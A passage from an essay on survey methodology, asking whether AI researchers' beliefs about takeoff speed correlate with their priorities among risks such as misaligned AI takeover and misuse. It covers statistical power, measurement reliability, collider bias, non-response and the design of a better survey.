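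To tell these cases apart, a survey team would need to question people before they choose a field and again several years later. Applicants to AI safety fellowships would be a good group to start with. The possible results are:

| | Differences between future technical and governance researchers at the start | Differences several years later |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs shape beliefs | None | Large |
| Beliefs shape the choice of job | Large | About the same |
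| Both | Moderate | Larger |

The team would have to keep questioning people after they leave the field. If researchers who disagree with their colleagues tend to quit, views in the two fields will diverge even if nobody changes their mind. It would also help to compare applicants who narrowly won a technical place with those who narrowly missed one and went into governance, since much of the difference between their careers would be due to chance.

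An experiment could test the effect of takeoff beliefs more directly by giving some researchers a strong argument for a fast takeoff and then asking all the participants about their priorities. Field tried something similar, randomly assigning respondents one of four readings. One was a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and another was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. None of the readings clearly changed people's answers. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The nine statements also wouldn't have shown a change in takeoff beliefs.

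## What samples of this size and kind can establish

Field's experiment had too few people to reveal a modest effect, and most of the surveys that bear on takeoff and risk have the same weakness. Even if the 2025 interviewees, the Summit respondents and the 2020 specialists had all answered clear questions about both takeoff speed and risk scenarios, an analyst cross-tabulating their answers could still have missed a link of ordinary strength, or found one that doesn't exist outside the group.

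### How strong a link has to be

Power is the probability of getting a statistically significant result (a p-value below 0.05) when a link of a given strength really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To reach that, a survey needs about

N = ((1.96 + 0.84)/C)² + 3 people, with C = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

Here r is the true correlation and C is its Fisher transformation. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power target. For a correlation of 0.2, C is ½ ln(1.2/0.8) ≈ 0.2027, so N ≈ (2.8/0.2027)² + 3 ≈ 194.

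Solving for r instead gives the weakest correlation that an analyst would detect 80% of the time:

| Survey | People | Weakest correlation detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a true 0.3 | Chance of detecting a true 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, 2025 | 25 | 0.54 | 31% | 16% |
| Summit, 2026 | 59 | 0.36 | 64% | 33% |
| Safety and governance researchers, 2020 | 75 | 0.32 | 75% | 41% |
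| AI Impacts, 2023 (estimated overlap between the argument question and the scenario ratings) | 145 | 0.23 | 96% | 68% |

A sample of 25 people has at least 90% power to detect a correlation only if the correlation is above about 0.6, according to the documentation for pamlj, a power analysis tool.

Correlations that strong are rare in research on people. *The reliability paradox*, a paper on why psychological tests often correlate poorly, cites a review of 708 correlations in personality and behavioural research. Three quarters were 0.29 or lower, and fewer than 3% were 0.5 or higher.

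Two beliefs might correlate more strongly than two personality traits if an argument connects them. Clara and Dev, who both fully accepted the single-system view, provide a rough estimate of how strongly. Their 60-point disagreement about takeoff produced a 14-point difference in the share they gave to a single-system takeover. If takeoff beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points, a difference of one standard deviation in those beliefs corresponds to a difference of about 6 points in the share. The shares had a standard deviation of about 16 points in 2020, so the correlation would be about 0.36. An analyst would probably detect a correlation of that size with 75 people but miss it with 25, even before allowing for careless or uncertain answers.

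Small samples also exaggerate the correlations they reveal. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, every significant result will be at least double that. When researchers publish mainly their significant results, the average published correlation is too high.

### Noisy answers

A respondent might give misuse 10% in March and 25% in April without having learned anything in between. The reliability of a question is the fraction of the variation in its answers that reflects real differences between people. If the errors in two questions are unrelated,

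observed correlation = true correlation × √(first reliability × second reliability).

If two questions each have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.4 between them appears as 0.4 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.24. Detecting a correlation of 0.4 requires 47 people, according to StatsDirect's *Sample Size for Pearson's Correlation*. By the same formula, detecting a correlation of 0.24 requires about 134.

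A reliability of 0.6 counts as good under common guidelines in psychology, so it isn't a pessimistic assumption. The published results of the 2020 survey include no reliability figures, but respondents' low certainty suggests that their answers were noisy. In 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded answers from about 200 people who gave AI a lower chance of reaching a milestone by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

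The form of the question also had a large effect on the answers. Respondents who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away. Others estimated the chance of HLMI by fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years. An analyst who pooled the two groups to adjust for timelines would treat many people who agree as if they disagreed.

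Reliability also falls when respondents hold similar beliefs. Suppose each person's stated AGI date contains a random error with a standard deviation of two years. In a group whose real beliefs have a standard deviation of four years, reliability is 4²/(4² + 2²) = 0.8. If the real beliefs have a standard deviation of only two years, reliability drops to 0.5. The Summit respondents gave unusually similar dates, so the same amount of error would have lowered reliability more there than in a broad survey.

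In principle, an analyst can correct for unreliable measurement by dividing the observed correlation by √(first reliability × second reliability), but the result is unstable. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. If both measures had a reliability of 0.6, the Summit's correlation of −0.25 between AGI dates and risk would become −0.42, but its already wide confidence interval would widen by the same proportion.

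Errors can also make answers correlate when the underlying beliefs don't. For example, people who rarely answer a probability question with anything below 20% will give high figures for both a fast takeoff and total risk. Scenario shares are less vulnerable to this because they have to add up to 100%.

### Who joins the field

More respondents would reduce the effect of chance, but wouldn't correct any distortion that who enters the field creates in the link between takeoff beliefs and risk priorities. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with two coins and a bell that sounds whenever either coin lands heads. The coins are independent, but someone who hears the bell and sees one tail knows that the other coin is heads.

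In a hypothetical group of 1,000 computer scientists, 20% expect a fast takeoff and 20% fear misuse. The two beliefs are independent, so 40 people hold both. The table compares two ways these beliefs might lead people into AI safety. In both, a tenth of those with neither belief join the field. In the first, half of everyone else joins. In the second, each belief triples a person's chance of joining.

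| | All 1,000 | Joined, if either belief is enough | Joined, if each belief triples the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold both beliefs | 40 | 20 | 36 |
| Expect a fast takeoff only | 160 | 80 | 48 |
| Fear misuse only | 160 | 80 | 48 |
| Hold neither | 640 | 64 | 64 |
| Fear misuse, among those who expect a fast takeoff | 20% | 20% | 43% |
| Fear misuse, among the rest | 20% | 56% | 43% |
| Correlation between the beliefs | 0 | −0.36 | 0 |

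If expecting a fast takeoff or fearing misuse is enough on its own to make someone join the field, members who don't expect a fast takeoff will usually have another reason to be there, often fear of misuse. A survey of the field would show that believers in a fast takeoff worry less about misuse, as the single-system view predicts, even if the two beliefs are unrelated among computer scientists in general. This false link would disappear if people with both worries were much more likely to join than people with only one. Nobody has measured which pattern is closer to the truth, but one serious fear about AI seems reason enough to change careers, so I expect some false link in surveys of the field.

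Real surveys have produced false links in this way. Munafò and colleagues describe a British study that has followed families since the early 1990s. Among about 7,000 mothers, genes associated with smoking had no detectable link to having a degree. The two were linked in a sub-study of about 800 mothers who had given DNA samples on several occasions. Non-smokers and graduates were both more likely to be in the sub-study.

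The size of the distortion depends on how strongly the beliefs affect who takes part. In simulations by Munafò and colleagues, moderate effects on participation produced biases so small that they were detectable only because each simulated study had about 500,000 participants. Biases that small would hardly matter in a sample of 75. But fears about AI probably affect who enters AI safety far more than smoking affects who joins a health study.

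### Who replies, and whom they work with

The 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues received answers from 75 of the 135 people invited, so it is more informative about that group than a sample of 75 from a large population would be. If the people who replied were in effect a random selection from the 135, the usual margins of error are multiplied by √((135 − 75)/(135 − 1)) ≈ 0.67. The margin on a result of 50% falls from about 11 percentage points to 8, and the weakest correlation that an analyst would usually detect falls from 0.32 to about 0.22. These smaller figures apply only to those 135 people in August 2020. Conclusions about later researchers, or about how such beliefs are related in general, require the larger margins.

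It also applies only if whether people replied was unrelated to their opinions. About 52 respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario. Depending on how the 60 invitees who didn't reply would have answered, the share of all 135 who had lowered their estimate could be anything from 39% to 83%. Those extremes are unlikely, but the reply rate alone can't rule them out.

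Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about non-response bias after AI Impacts announced its 2023 results. One thought a 15% response rate was too low to say much about AI researchers in general, and pointed out that leading medical journals expect more than 60%. Another considered how large the bias could be. About 40% of respondents gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10% chance. For the true figure to be 20%, worried researchers would have to have been roughly three times as likely to reply as the rest. The commenter found this implausible, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI and response rates differed between demographic groups by at most about 1.5-fold. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to reply, the true figure would be about 31%.

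The second commenter has the better argument about averages, and selective response often distorts links between beliefs less than it distorts averages. If believers in a fast takeoff reply twice as often as sceptics, whatever else they think, the survey will contain too many believers, but the fraction of believers who put misaligned AI first will still be right. That fraction can be wrong when replying depends on both beliefs, as in the example of people joining the field.

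Grace and colleagues used public information to compare samples of people who did and didn't reply to the 2023 survey. Industry researchers were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't. In the 2025 interviews, company researchers were the most likely to see a clear path to automated AI research, so the 2023 survey may underrepresent researchers who expect a fast takeoff.

Respondents may not form their opinions independently. Participants told Field and colleagues that people with similar affiliations tend to think alike, and everyone interviewed at a leading AI company described regular discussions of self-improving AI at work. The 2020 invitations went to at least twelve organisations and to independent researchers, which suggests about six respondents per organisation.

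Let ρ be the fraction of the variation in a belief that lies between organisations rather than within them. For a correlation between two beliefs, with values ρ₁ and ρ₂, 75 people in groups of six colleagues give about as much information as 75/(1 + 5 × ρ₁ × ρ₂) independent people. If colleagues agree mildly, with ρ at 0.2 for both beliefs, the effective sample is about 62 people, and the weakest correlation an analyst would usually detect rises from 0.32 to 0.35. If they agree strongly, with ρ at 0.5 for both, the effective sample falls to about 33 people, less than half the original, and the weakest detectable correlation rises to 0.47.

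Shared reading can also make beliefs correlate, because people can pick up several beliefs from one essay or book. Suppose 30 respondents accepted both a fast takeoff and the danger of a single misaligned AI after reading the same book. Their answers would show that the book was persuasive, but not that people who reach either belief on their own tend to reach the other. Recruiting through personal contacts, as Field and colleagues partly did, makes it more likely that respondents have read the same things.

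### What a correlation, or its absence, would mean

Even a strong correlation in a large sample wouldn't show that takeoff beliefs cause priorities, since priorities may influence beliefs or a person's job may affect both. Adjusting for a third factor such as a job is the usual remedy, but it can also introduce error. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* distinguishes confounders from colliders. A confounder influences both of the things being compared, so ignoring it can create a false link. Adjusting for a collider, which both of them influence, can create one too.

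A researcher's employer could be a confounder or a collider. If colleagues shape both beliefs, the employer is a confounder, and the analyst should compare people within the same organisation. If a laboratory attracts people who either expect a fast takeoff or fear misuse, the employer is a collider, and comparing people within the laboratory would make the two beliefs look negatively correlated, as in the example of the whole field. To decide whether to compare people within organisations, the analyst needs to know what they believed before they took the job.

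A result close to zero would be just as hard to interpret. If the observed correlation were zero, the 95% interval would run from −0.23 to +0.23 with 75 people and from −0.40 to +0.40 with 25. If both questions had a reliability of 0.6, the interval for 75 people would allow a true correlation of up to 0.38 in either direction. Narrowing the interval for the observed correlation to within 0.1 of zero would take about 385 people.

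A correlation can also be zero when a belief matters a lot. Suppose researchers think AI-enabled human takeover is most likely at moderate speeds, because in a very fast takeoff the AI escapes its owners' control and in a very slow one institutions adapt. The share of researchers who put this risk first would rise and then fall as expected speed increased, and the correlation could be zero. Or suppose expecting a fast takeoff makes people who think alignment is easy worry more about dictators, and people who think it is hard worry less. The two effects could cancel out across the whole sample. An analyst should therefore plot the answers and compare these groups before concluding that takeoff beliefs don't matter.

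### A survey that would test the link

A better survey would ask separately about each quantity:

| Quantity | Possible question | Problem it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | How likely is AI to go from matching experts at all computer-based work to vastly surpassing them in under a month, in 1–12 months, in 1–10 years, or more slowly? | Private definitions of "fast" |
| Timelines | When will AI first match experts at all computer-based work? | Confusing an early arrival with a fast takeoff |
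| Total risk | How likely is AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | Mistaking general worry for worry about one scenario |
| Scenario shares | If AI causes such a catastrophe, how likely is each scenario to be the cause? | Ratings that people can raise for every risk at once |
| Priorities | How would you divide an extra $100 million among work on these risks? | Disagreement about whether the budget is fixed |

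The scenario descriptions should leave out words like "quickly" and "gradually". For example, one description could be "a single AI system with goals its developers did not intend gains lasting control of the future". Human takeover, war and other misuse need separate options, because the competing views lead to different predictions about them.

Respondents should give scenario shares three times: overall, assuming a fast takeoff, and assuming a slow one. Comparing each person's fast and slow answers removes many stable differences between people, so it needs fewer respondents. If the difference between those answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, 75 respondents would be enough to detect an average shift of about 8 points. But respondents who see the two questions together may infer that their answers should differ. The survey team could reduce this problem by asking for the overall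 shares first and giving half the respondents the slow version before the fast one. These answers would show whether researchers think speed matters, but only a comparison between people would show whether those who expect different speeds have different priorities.

That comparison needs at least 200 respondents. If the reliabilities are 0.6, 200 respondents would usually be enough to detect a true correlation of about 0.33, but detecting a true correlation of 0.2 would take more than 500. Improving the measurement is cheaper than recruiting that many people. If the team asks each question in two different ways and averages the answers, the reliability rises from 0.6 to 2 × 0.6/(1 + 0.6) = 0.75, provided the errors in the two versions are unrelated. The sample needed to detect a true correlation of 0.3 then falls from 240 to 153. Asking some respondents the questions again two weeks later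 would help measure the actual reliability of their answers.

The team should also publish its choice of main comparison in advance, because testing takeoff beliefs against five unrelated scenario ratings gives about a 23% chance of finding at least one significant result by luck.

Starting from a complete list of eligible researchers would help, because the survey team could then compare those who reply with those who don't. AI Impacts' experience suggests keeping the invitation vague and paying people. In a 2023 trial, offering $50 raised the response rate substantially, although a member of the AI Impacts team said that offering $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered it. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel may already be large enough.

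Repeating the survey with the same people would show whether those who change their minds about takeoff later change their priorities. This would be better evidence of cause than a single survey, although one event could still change both. Changes are harder to measure than opinions because each measured change includes the errors in two answers. If a question has a reliability of 0.8 and answers in successive years correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the change is only (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Studying changes therefore requires a larger sample than studying a single year. The analysis could follow *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study*, a plan for analysing a panel survey, which includes checks on how far unreliable answers and unmeasured causes could alter the results.

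Finally, the team should release each person's answers, but in a small field an employer, a job title and an unusual forecast may together identify someone. The team could ask for consent at the start, replace employers' names with random codes, and combine organisations that have only a few respondents. Other analysts could then account for colleagues' tendency to answer alike without learning who said what.
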